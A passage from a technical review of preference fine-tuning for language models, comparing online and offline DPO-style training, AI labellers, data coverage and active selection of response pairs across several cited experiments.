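The theory behind IPO predicts that training will improve on whichever model generated the data, assuming that this model gives every possible response some appreciable probability. A well-trained model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses. In further tests, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Training on pairs from two later stages of the online run worked poorly, even though one response was usually much better than the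 other.

Other studies have found that better responses do help DPO, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three of them. The findings are compatible if better responses help only while they remain close to what the model already writes.

A third possible explanation is accuracy in predicting which response wins, but higher accuracy didn't go with better responses. A language model trained with IPO or DPO can make these predictions through its implicit reward. On the training pairs, the separate preference models were right about 70–90% of the time, while the offline language models peaked at about 70%. The online models, which wrote the best responses, predicted the winners in the original dataset slightly less than half the time.

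A change during training partly explains this odd result. Every model became less likely to produce the winning responses in the dataset, and the fall was steepest in offline training. A model can learn to separate a winner from a loser by making both less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The lost probability moves to other responses, and an offline dataset contains no feedback on those. An online model samples from its new distribution at the next step, so its mistakes soon get labelled.

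If lowering the probability of losing responses causes the problem, a loss that ignores them should be less sensitive to the order of the data. Tang and colleagues tested a loss that trains only on the winner of each pair. Offline training on the original data still did worse than online training, except on Chat Arena, but offline training on shuffled online data roughly matched online training. With this loss, the order of the data mattered little as long as it contained the right responses.

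Tang and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training language models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same preference model. On two of the three tasks they examined, training on shuffled data came much closer to matching online training as the models grew. The gap between online training and training on ordinary offline data closed more slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would eventually disappear.

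### When the labeller changes too

Guo and colleagues found a very large advantage for online training in an experiment where a large PaLM 2 model judged a small one's responses at every step. Human raters compared the online models with offline models trained with the same loss.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
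| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summarisation, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summarisation, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

SLiC is another loss for labelled pairs, which stops widening the model's margin between the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough. The online models tended to write longer responses, which raters often prefer, but on summarisation the raters also scored online DPO higher among responses of similar length.

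These figures reflect a change of labeller as well as the use of fresh responses, because the offline models learned from people's labels and the online models from those of the large PaLM 2 model. Guo and colleagues varied the size of the labeller on the summarisation task and used Gemini Pro as the judge. Online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time with the largest labeller, 46.7% with a middle-sized one and 35.8% with one the same size as the model being trained. Human raters gave the model trained with the smallest labeller an average quality score of 3.41 out of 5, against 3.46 for offline DPO. Much of the 82.1% win rate therefore depends on having a very good labeller.

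Another comparison, by Guo and colleagues, used two online models that each learned from their own fresh responses. One got its labels directly from the large PaLM 2 model. The other got them from a fixed reward model taken from the AI-feedback baseline, for which the same PaLM 2 model had supplied the feedback. The model trained with the fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the other, so fresh PaLM 2 labels helped a lot even when both models had fresh responses. Online DPO took 4,000 steps to overtake offline DPO on summarisation, which at 128 pairs per step used about 512,000 fresh labels, far more than most experiments could afford.

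Later work suggests other reasons to be careful with AI labels. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) attributes nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning with AI feedback to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the earlier fine-tuning examples. The form of the feedback matters too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report better results than Guo and colleagues' method when the AI labeller scores each response numerically instead of picking a winner.

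### Fresh responses without fresh labels

The word "online" can refer to the responses or to the labels. *D2PO* (2024) points out that classic RLHF is online only in its responses, because the language model keeps generating new ones but the reward model learned from labels on a fixed set of responses. Tang and colleagues' online arm was also online only in its responses, while Guo and colleagues' was online in both responses and labels.

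An experiment by Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, helps to separate the two. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness prompts and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the labeller. Each method used 77,000 labels. Offline DPO used them all on responses generated in advance. Iterative DPO used 25,000 on such responses and the other 52,000 over three rounds, on pairs of one response from the current model and one from the starting model.

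They also tested two methods that generate new responses but get no new labels from the simulated labeller. Both fit a reward model to the original 77,000 labels and use it to label the new responses. The first, RSO, tries to get the responses that a fully trained model would give in a single round of sampling. It samples from the starting model and keeps each response with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. If the best response's estimated reward is 1 higher than a typical response's and β is 0.1, RSO keeps only about one sample in 22,000. The second, multi-step RSO, does this in stages. With 11 stages, each would keep about 40% of its samples.

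| Method | New responses | New labels from simulated labeller | Reward, helpfulness prompts | Reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | None | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | One stage | None | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | Several stages | None | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | Three rounds | 52,000 of the 77,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

On the helpfulness prompts, iterative DPO gained 0.52 over offline DPO, and multi-step RSO gained 0.44. Multi-step RSO therefore achieved about 85% of iterative DPO's improvement without any new labels, though this comparison is rough because the two methods also choose their responses differently. The simulated labeller may also have favoured longer responses, since iterative DPO's average response grew from 161 tokens after the first round to 263 after the third. In 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4, iterative DPO beat offline DPO 42 times,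 lost 13 and tied 45.

Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a language model trained on the same labels, because judging responses is simpler than writing them. Tang and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this. If this explanation is right, a reward model learns more from a limited set of labels, and generating fresh responses is a way to transfer what the reward model has learned to the language model.

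That transfer works only while the reward model remains accurate. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online run moved away from the original responses. This could explain why new labels helped little in Xiong and colleagues' three rounds but a great deal in Guo and colleagues' much longer runs, although the longer runs also added many more labels.

*RLHF Workflow*, a published recipe for iterative training, uses a preference model built from public datasets because open-source developers usually can't get new human labels.

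Because labels from a reward model can add so much, a passive baseline for active exploration should have them whenever the active method does.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the advantage of online training to the KL penalty. In classic RLHF, the penalty is an average over responses from the current model, so it penalizes any drift from the reference model. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so the model can drift on other responses without being penalized.

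For example, suppose there are three possible responses and the starting model only ever gives the first two. The best attainable model then also gives only those two. If DPO sets both of their implicit rewards too low by 0.01, with β at 0.1, their combined probability falls from 100% to about 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response, however bad it is. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that DPO's result can be arbitrarily far from the best attainable model.

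In their positive results for both methods, the trained model's shortfall is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's responses. For DPO, $C$ is the largest factor by which any candidate model could raise the probability of any response. For classic RLHF with learned rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed $2R/\beta$, so $C$ is the largest such factor among only the candidates within that distance. This second $C$ is never larger than the first and may be much smaller.

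Song and colleagues propose a remedy based on this argument, called HyPO, that needs no new preference labels. It trains on a fixed dataset with the DPO loss but also samples responses from the current model to compute the KL penalty. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, although the standard deviation across three runs was about 2.5 points for each method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. Training can therefore get some of the benefit of fresh responses without anyone judging them, though HyPO still did worse than classic RLHF on summarisation.

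Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay rules out variety as a sufficient explanation, but it is compatible with Song and colleagues' account. The shuffled dataset contained everything that the online run had covered, but Song and colleagues' condition for DPO is much stricter, because it concerns every response that the model in training might drift towards. The replay contained only responses that a different model had produced. A model that learns from the same data in another order drifts towards other responses, and the replay has no feedback on those.

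Excess drift can't fully explain why offline training does worse, though. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same guarantee as classic RLHF if its KL divergence stayed within the same limit, but when Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence, offline training still did worse. The lower accuracy of the language model's implicit reward may account for some of the remaining difference. Some may also arise because two models with the same KL divergence from the starting model can have changed in very different ways.

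*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* adds a reason why order matters. It proves, for a simplified language model with Bradley–Terry labels, that training on a large enough batch of on-policy data makes the model's own samples cover the best model better, so the next batch is more informative. Shuffling breaks this sequence because the model gets late-stage responses before it has moved close to them.

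*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and two standard preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. As in Tang and colleagues' study, a reward model fitted to the offline data labelled the fresh responses. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely produced the highest-reward responses. Losses that reduce the probability of losing responses also helped most in that case, and combining the two helped more than using either alone. When the starting model already gave good responses often, ordinary fine-tuning on offline data could be enough.

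This may be why Chat Arena was an exception in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Offline fine-tuning on the winning responses did about as well there as online training, as we would expect if good responses were already common. They didn't measure how common good responses were, so this explanation is a guess.

The pattern that Tajwar and colleagues found also resembles the first prediction from bandit theory, that active exploration helps most when good responses are rare. Passive on-policy sampling and active exploration therefore tend to help on the same prompts, so a large gain over offline training on those prompts could come from either.

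Theory does not guarantee that online training performs best, either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that classic RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others, depending partly on how well the reward model and the language model can each represent what they have to learn.

### How often to refresh the responses

If slightly stale data is harmless, a developer can refresh the responses occasionally instead of at every step, which is cheaper and easier to run in parallel. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stale data does harm by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different numbers of steps between updates of the copy of the model that generates responses.

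The experiments on general instructions used 1,000 real user prompts, and a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses in every arm. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and Math500. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2.0, and those scores are adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard is a set of harder instructions judged by GPT-4o, and Math500 is a set of mathematics problems.

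| Responses refreshed | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Every step (online DPO) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

Training on fresh responses roughly doubled the gain from DPO. Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 26 points and online DPO raised it by 56, with the same reward model and loss. On Math500 the gains were about 6 and 11 points. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method common in training reasoning models, scored 75.2 on AlpacaEval and 58.1 on Math500, so the online advantage doesn't depend on one particular loss.

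Refreshing at every step added little. On Math500, the scores for all three refresh rates were within two points of each other, and the standard errors were more than one point. The clearest difference was on Arena-Hard, where refreshing every 10 steps scored 7 points lower than refreshing every step. But on AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps did better than refreshing every 5. Reversals like this suggest that results vary by at least a few points from run to run, so the experiment can't detect small differences between refresh rates.

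These results don't show that two or three rounds are enough. Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on general instructions lasted up to 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps could mean 150 rounds. Refreshing every 100 steps, or about 15 times, was too unstable on those prompts with the settings they used. They also tested only one starting model. Asghari and colleagues' iterative version changed models much less often and is closer to what developers usually mean by iterative training.

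The comparison between a few rounds and none is clearer. Besides Xiong and colleagues' three rounds, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO. Its iterative version fits a preference model to the offline labels, then in each round generates several responses per prompt and trains on the two that the model ranks highest and lowest. Here too, the gain needed no new labels from outside, although some of it may come from choosing such strongly contrasting pairs. The paper also proposes an offline method intended to capture the same gain.

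A model that samples only from itself can lose the variety it needs to discover better responses, even while its scores improve. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell sharply under both iterative and online training, so the models' responses were becoming less varied. The fall was smaller on general instructions. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss to keep entropy up, but found entropy hard to hold steady.

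## Experiments that choose response pairs from a fixed language model

During online training, the model's responses improve while an active method selects pairs, so a gain could come from the better responses or from the selection. Several experiments avoid this problem by fixing the responses or the model that writes them. In the best known of these, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a good selection rule needed about a tenth as many labels as random selection.

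### The Gemini Nano experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two. A simulated labeller built on the much larger Gemini Pro chose between them. After each batch of 32 labels, the researchers updated the reward model, and the selection rule used the new version for the next batch.

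The reward model passed Nano's internal representation of a prompt and response through a "head", a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which was the only part trained on the labels.

To test a reward model, the researchers generated 100 responses from Nano to each of 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the simulated labeller compared the response that the reward model scored highest with a single ordinary response from Nano. The results are averages over five random seeds.

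This best-of-100 procedure replaces reinforcement learning in the experiment. It can make a response at most 100 times more likely than under Nano, far less than full training with a small β allows. The experiment therefore tests the search for the best of Nano's fairly common responses, and it provides little evidence about responses that Nano would write once in a million attempts.

Two of the selection rules need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so they used a reward model with an ensemble of ten heads. Each head started from different random weights, and a penalty pulled it back towards those weights during training. The heads agree where there are enough labels to overcome the penalty, and keep some of their initial differences elsewhere.

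The ensemble is a simple case of an epistemic neural network, a network with an additional random input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. Here the index is a number from 1 to 10 that selects the head to use. Larger ensembles performed better, but adding heads beyond about ten helped only marginally.

### The selection rules

**Passive sampling** uses no reward model.

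1. Sample a response from the language model.
2. Sample another, and repeat until it differs from the first.

**Boltzmann sampling** uses a reward model with one head.

1. Generate $N = 100$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for prompt $x$.
2. Compute the reward $r(x, y_n)$ of each candidate.
3. Give each candidate the probability
$$q_n = \frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}}$$
4. Draw two different candidates with these probabilities.

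The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours high rewards. A very high temperature makes the rule the same as passive sampling, and a very low one makes it pick the two highest-scoring candidates. Low temperatures worked best.

**Infomax** uses the ensemble.

1. Generate 100 candidates.
2. Draw 30 heads at random, with repeats, and compute every candidate's reward under each.
3. For every pair of candidates and every head drawn, compute the probability that the first candidate beats the second.
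4. Compute the variance of that probability across the heads.
5. Pick the pair with the largest variance.

**Double Thompson sampling** also uses the ensemble.

1. Generate 100 candidates.
2. Draw a head at random and pick the candidate that it scores highest.
3. Draw another head at random and take its highest-scoring candidate. Repeat until this differs from the first pick.
4. If 30 draws produce no different candidate, pick the second one at random.

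### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three candidates, A, B and C, and the ensemble's three heads give them the following invented rewards.

| Candidate | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.83 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

For infomax, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each difference in reward into a probability. Under head 1, for example, A leads B by 0.5, so A wins 62% of the time. (The formula for infomax that Dwaracherla and colleagues print leaves out the exponentials, but their training loss and simulated labeller include them.)

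| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 62% | 38% | 62% | 0.020 |
| A beats C | 62% | 92% | 98% | 0.037 |
| B beats C | 50% | 95% | 97% | 0.071 |

Infomax picks B and C because the heads disagree most about that pair. The label will mainly help establish how bad C is. But no head ranks C first, so the label is unlikely to change which response the reward model chooses.

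Double Thompson sampling draws a head and picks the response that head scores highest, which is A for heads 1 and 3 and B for head 2. It then redraws heads until one scores the other response highest. Unless all 30 redraws fail, which is very unlikely, it sends A and B to the labeller, and that comparison determines which response is best.

Boltzmann sampling at a low temperature would usually pick A and B too, if its single head gave the average rewards. The two rules differ when a response has a low average but might still be the best. If head 3 gave C a reward of 4 instead of −1, C's average would rise to 2.17, still the lowest of the three. At a temperature of 0.1, Boltzmann sampling would then include C in fewer than 1% of its pairs. Double Thompson sampling would include it in two thirds, because each head would give its highest reward to a different response.

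### Results

Double Thompson sampling performed best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann sampling, the best of the many rules tested that used only one head.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor, as in the worked example. Early on, when the reward model has had little training, almost any information is useful.

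They also followed one test prompt through training, using two responses so close that the simulated labeller preferred the better one only 57.5% of the time. Under double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's estimate for the better response sometimes fell below 50%, but its uncertainty range always extended above 50%, and by 40,000 labels the estimate was above 50% too. The Boltzmann model's estimate ended below 50%. A rule that uses only a single estimate does not specifically prioritise rechecking a response that it has wrongly rated low.

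For this to work, the heads' disagreement has to reflect real uncertainty about which response is better. One test is to predict several labels jointly. Suppose half the heads give A a 90% chance of beating B and the other half give it 10%. The ensemble's average is 50%, so it predicts one label as well as a single head that gives A a 50% chance. But for two labels on the same pair, the ensemble gives an 82% chance that they match, while the single head gives 50%. If one response really is much better, the ensemble's joint prediction is more accurate.

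Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this kind of test on reward models trained with 40,000 labels. They drew two comparisons at random, repeated them in a random sequence, and measured how well each model predicted all the labels in the sequence jointly. The ensemble did much better than the single head at this joint prediction, although the two predicted individual labels on ordinary pairs about equally well. The ensemble was therefore better at distinguishing uncertainty about the reward from noise in the labels.

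### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty estimates

The best-of-100 test depends on the reward model's accuracy among the highest-scoring responses, and passive sampling provides few labels comparing those responses. Only one in 10,000 random pairs has both responses in the top 1% of what Nano writes for a prompt, so 30,000 labels include about three such pairs. The reward model therefore has to score the top responses by extrapolating from comparisons of ordinary ones.

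Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses also tends to select responses that the reward model has overrated. Labelling high-scoring responses finds and corrects these mistakes. Any rule that sends such responses to the labeller should therefore beat passive sampling in this test, whether or not it uses uncertainty estimates.

Boltzmann sampling is a useful control because it selects high-scoring responses for labeling, as double Thompson sampling does, but does not use uncertainty estimates. Its advantage over passive sampling shows the value of concentrating on high-scoring responses. Only the further advantage of double Thompson sampling is evidence that uncertainty estimates help, so the tenfold saving over passive sampling overstates their contribution.

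Even that further advantage has other possible causes. Double Thompson sampling used ten heads, compared with one for Boltzmann sampling, and averaging them may reduce errors at the top of the ranking. The similar accuracy on individual labels doesn't rule this out, because ordinary pairs rarely include top responses. Infomax also had ten heads and still ended far behind, so a larger reward model can't be the whole explanation. Testing Boltzmann sampling with the average of ten heads would settle the question.

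Diversity between the two responses may also matter. At a low temperature, Boltzmann sampling picks the two highest-scoring candidates, which may be nearly identical. Two heads that score different responses highest are more likely to pick answers that differ in substance. A single-head rule that avoided near-duplicates might reduce the gap.

The size of the saving also depends on how the passive learner used its labels. The researchers trained each reward model on random samples from its latest 3,200 labels and discarded older ones. Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,200 labels to match passive sampling at 30,000, so it had discarded almost none, while the passive learner had discarded almost 27,000. Those discarded labels had already influenced the passive learner's weights, but it might have needed fewer than 30,000 if it had kept them all.

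Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the saving in labels from active exploration grew with the number of labels collected, and suggested that it might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels. But every method's win rate levelled off during the experiment, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the reward models. When the win rate of passive exploration flattens, the ratio of labels needed by the two methods can grow even if the gap between their win rates does not.

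A tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed is at least plausible in theory, because choosing each pair from a pool of 100 responses can get a rare response labeled up to 50 times as often.

### When ensemble disagreement doesn't help

An earlier experiment with real human labels found no benefit from active selection. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used 92,858 existing comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that a selection rule ranked as most informative. They repeated this until they had 4,096 labels.

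One study tested three rules for choosing comparisons. The first chose the comparison on which an ensemble disagreed most. The second drew one member of the ensemble and chose the comparison that member scored highest. The third ignored the ensemble's disagreement and chose the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50. None did significantly better than random choice over five seeds.

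The 50–50 rule probably failed because it favours pairs with noisy labels. To find out why the ensemble also failed, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated labeller whose exact probabilities they knew. This let them check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. Disagreement and error were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and a maximum of 0.36, reached with 42 members. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

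Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar, since they all started from the same pretrained language model. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every member shares. But a common starting model doesn't always make an ensemble useless. Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble was useful even though its ten heads had more in common, as they all took the same frozen representation as input. Dwaracherla and colleagues also penalised each head for moving away from its own starting weights and tuned how much the heads differed at the start, and both steps may help.

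The tests also measured different things. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, where knowing more about the best responses has no special value. Their selection rules could choose only among existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that generating new ones might help. There was also little room for improvement. A reward model of the same size, trained on the full dataset, agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points, while random guessing would agree 50% of the time. A moderate saving in labels would therefore have been hard to detect.

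Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the same human labels with a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters and an ensemble of small networks on top. They scored each pair by the information that its label should provide about which member is right:

$$U = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

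Here $K$ is the number of members, $p_k$ is member $k$'s probability that the first response wins, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest at 50–50. If every member predicts 50–50, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. If some members confidently predict one winner and others the opposite, the score is high. In the worked example, the score is 0.22 bits for B against C and 0.04 bits for A against B, so this rule, like infomax, would choose B against C.

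On the Reddit summaries, choosing pairs by this score alone did no better than choosing them at random, as Gleave and Irving also found. Melo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They chose 320 pairs at a time without updating the ensemble between picks, so a batch could include many similar pairs. The dataset has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and about 30% of the pairs in a typical batch repeated a prompt.

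To fix this, they added a second term to the score to favour prompts unlike those already chosen. The combined rule matched random choice with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, a type of text absent from training. The saving on Reddit was about the same when they replaced the frozen model with ones of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters.

Removing either the uncertainty term or the term that spread choices over different prompts made the combined rule worse, so uncertainty helped when combined with that spread. These gains are in how well a reward model predicts human labels. Melo and colleagues didn't use the reward models to choose better responses or to train a language model to produce them.

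Redundancy is probably a smaller problem in the Gemini Nano experiment, because the prompts arrived at random and the rules chose only which responses to compare. Batches of 32 also left less room for repetition than batches of 320.

### Choosing from a pool of existing pairs

The largest saving with a fixed pool comes from Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Their method doesn't use an ensemble. It represents each pair by $z$, the difference between a language model's internal representations of the two responses, and computes

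$$b = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum covers the pairs already chosen, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The method labels the pairs with the largest $b$, meaning those that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, a difference of length 1 in an unexplored direction has a $b$ of 1. After ten labels on pairs with exactly that difference, its $b$ falls to 0.30. The labels themselves never enter the formula, so the method could choose every pair before anyone labelled the first one.

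Das and colleagues first tested this on 5,000 pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2, with a classifier that preferred positive sentiment as the labeller. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by the method, than on 40% chosen at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train two language models, one with a reward model fitted to 10% of the pairs, chosen by the method, and the other with a reward model fitted to a random 40%. The first language model won 60% of comparisons with the second. Positive sentiment is an unusually simple preference, though, and a few well-spread examples may be enough to learn it.

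Their dialogue experiment used more realistic preferences, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and a larger reward model as the labeller. The active method again won 60% of comparisons against random choice, with 2,000 labels each. But the researchers had built the pool to make careful selection important. Pairs with nearly equal rewards made up about 43% of the original data and 56% of the pool, while clear-cut pairs fell from 19% to 12.5%. Random choice therefore used more of its labels on pairs whose labels were close to random than it would have on the original data.

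Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink, but they measure it on the worst prompt. In their example, one of $N$ prompts differs from all the others, and there are far fewer than $N$ labels. Random choice probably misses the unusual prompt, and the model then falls short on it by $\log(N-1)$ in reward. With 10,000 prompts, the shortfall is 9.2 on that prompt and less than 0.001 on average. The theorem therefore matters much more for rare but dangerous requests than for a win rate averaged over ordinary ones.

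In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) tested selection on existing response pairs with DPO and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the response probabilities changed. They used this to compute an optimistic and a pessimistic reward for each available response, then scored each prompt by the gap between its highest optimistic reward and its highest pessimistic one. From every 128 unlabelled prompts, they chose the 32 with the largest gaps.

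The gap rule did better than random choice late in training, and also better than a rule that chose the responses with the most variable probabilities. Its advantage over the variability rule fits the explanation for infomax's decline, since both results suggest that uncertainty about the best response is a better basis for choosing pairs than uncertainty in general. But Mehta and colleagues describe the results as noisy, and they could run only a few seeds.

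Their main method samples responses from the model in training, so it doesn't belong to the fixed-model design. It also changes both the prompts and the responses, comparing the current model's most promising response with a random one from the starting model. They report improvements of more than 13% over baselines across their experiments, but don't give a figure for labels saved.

### Later tests

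Research since 2025 has focused on simpler measures of uncertainty. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared eight scoring rules on two datasets, using representations from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rules from classical experimental design did well when applied to the reward model's last layer. These rules belong to the same family as Das and colleagues' formula, and their results suggest that an ensemble isn't always necessary.

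Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that Das and colleagues' method wastes labels on poor responses. Their method chooses prompts in a similar way but always includes the response with the highest estimated reward in the pair. It picks the other response by Thompson sampling or by an optimistic estimate. They tested it on synthetic preference problems, so their experiments don't show whether it helps with real language model responses.

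*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a reward head on a frozen model, Gemma 2, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did with Gemini Nano. It improves on their design by using 50 seeds instead of five, and by having separate models, rather than the labeller, score the best of eight responses.

None of these three papers repeats the comparison behind the tenfold saving. The follow-up by Asghari and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, also updates the language model, so it can't confirm the result for a fixed one. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues used it to build training datasets from the responses of many language models.

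## Experiments that choose response pairs while the language model is trained

When the language model trains on the labels, a good choice of pairs can make the reward model more accurate, which in turn can help the language model write better candidates for the next round. To separate the effect of selection from that of fresh responses, an experiment needs a passive arm that also samples from the current model and differs from the active arm only in how pairs are chosen. Liu et al. and Asghari et al. both included a passive online arm, but in each case it also differs from the active arm in other ways.

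### SEA

Liu and colleagues tested their method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), on summarising Reddit posts. They trained open Pythia models from 2023 with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts and a budget of 50,000 labels. The labels came from an open Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. The summary with the higher score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise.

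For each prompt, SEA goes through these steps:

1. The current language model writes 20 candidate summaries.
2. SEA draws one head at random from an ensemble of 20 and takes the candidate that this head scores highest.
3. As the opponent, it takes the candidate whose chance against the first pick the heads disagree about most.
4. The labeller compares the two.
5. The label updates the ensemble and the language model.

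The heads share a frozen model of 0.4 billion parameters. Like the reward model in the Gemini Nano experiment, it is much smaller than the labeller, to reflect that human preferences are probably more complex than any reward model can represent.

Step 2 is Thompson sampling, and step 3 is close to infomax. In the previous section's worked example, A and B could each have been the best response, and the heads disagreed about how bad C was. Double Thompson sampling compared A with B, and infomax compared B with C. SEA would compare A with C two thirds of the time and B with C otherwise. It also uses labels on C, but always compares C with a response that might be the best.

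SEA beat passive online training, which beat offline training, at all three model sizes and with all three training losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). Each result is an average of three runs. With DPO, passive online training needed 2 to 5 times as many labels as SEA to reach the same win rates. Liu and colleagues also reran XPO and active preference learning, the method that Oh and colleagues later tested, and SEA beat both.

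The range of 2 to 5 comes from runs with DPO, the loss that worked best with SEA. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, offline training reached a win rate of about 70% against the starting model with each of the three losses, but SEA improved on this much more with DPO than with IPO or SLiC. The range also excludes SEA's highest win rates, which the passive arm never reached.

SEA's advantage doesn't seem to come from the noiseless labeller. In a further run with GPT-4o-mini comparing the summaries instead, the curves were more erratic, but SEA still learned fastest and finished highest.

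### Taking SEA apart

SEA makes several additions to online DPO at once, so Liu and colleagues built seven variants, all with DPO and the 1-billion-parameter model. Some generate several responses at test time and return the one the ensemble scores highest (best-of-N).

| Variant | Pairs sent to labeller | Language model trains on | Answers at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online DPO) | Random | Real labels | Language model alone |
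| 2 | Chosen | Real labels | Language model alone |
| 3 (SEA) | Chosen | Real and made-up labels | Language model alone |
| 4 | Random | Real labels | Best-of-N |
| 5 | Chosen | Real labels | Best-of-N |
| 6 | Chosen | Real and made-up labels | Best-of-N |
| 7 | Chosen | Nothing | Best-of-N from starting model |

Variant 3 beat variant 2, which beat variant 1. The order was the same with best-of-N, where variant 6 came first and variant 4 last.

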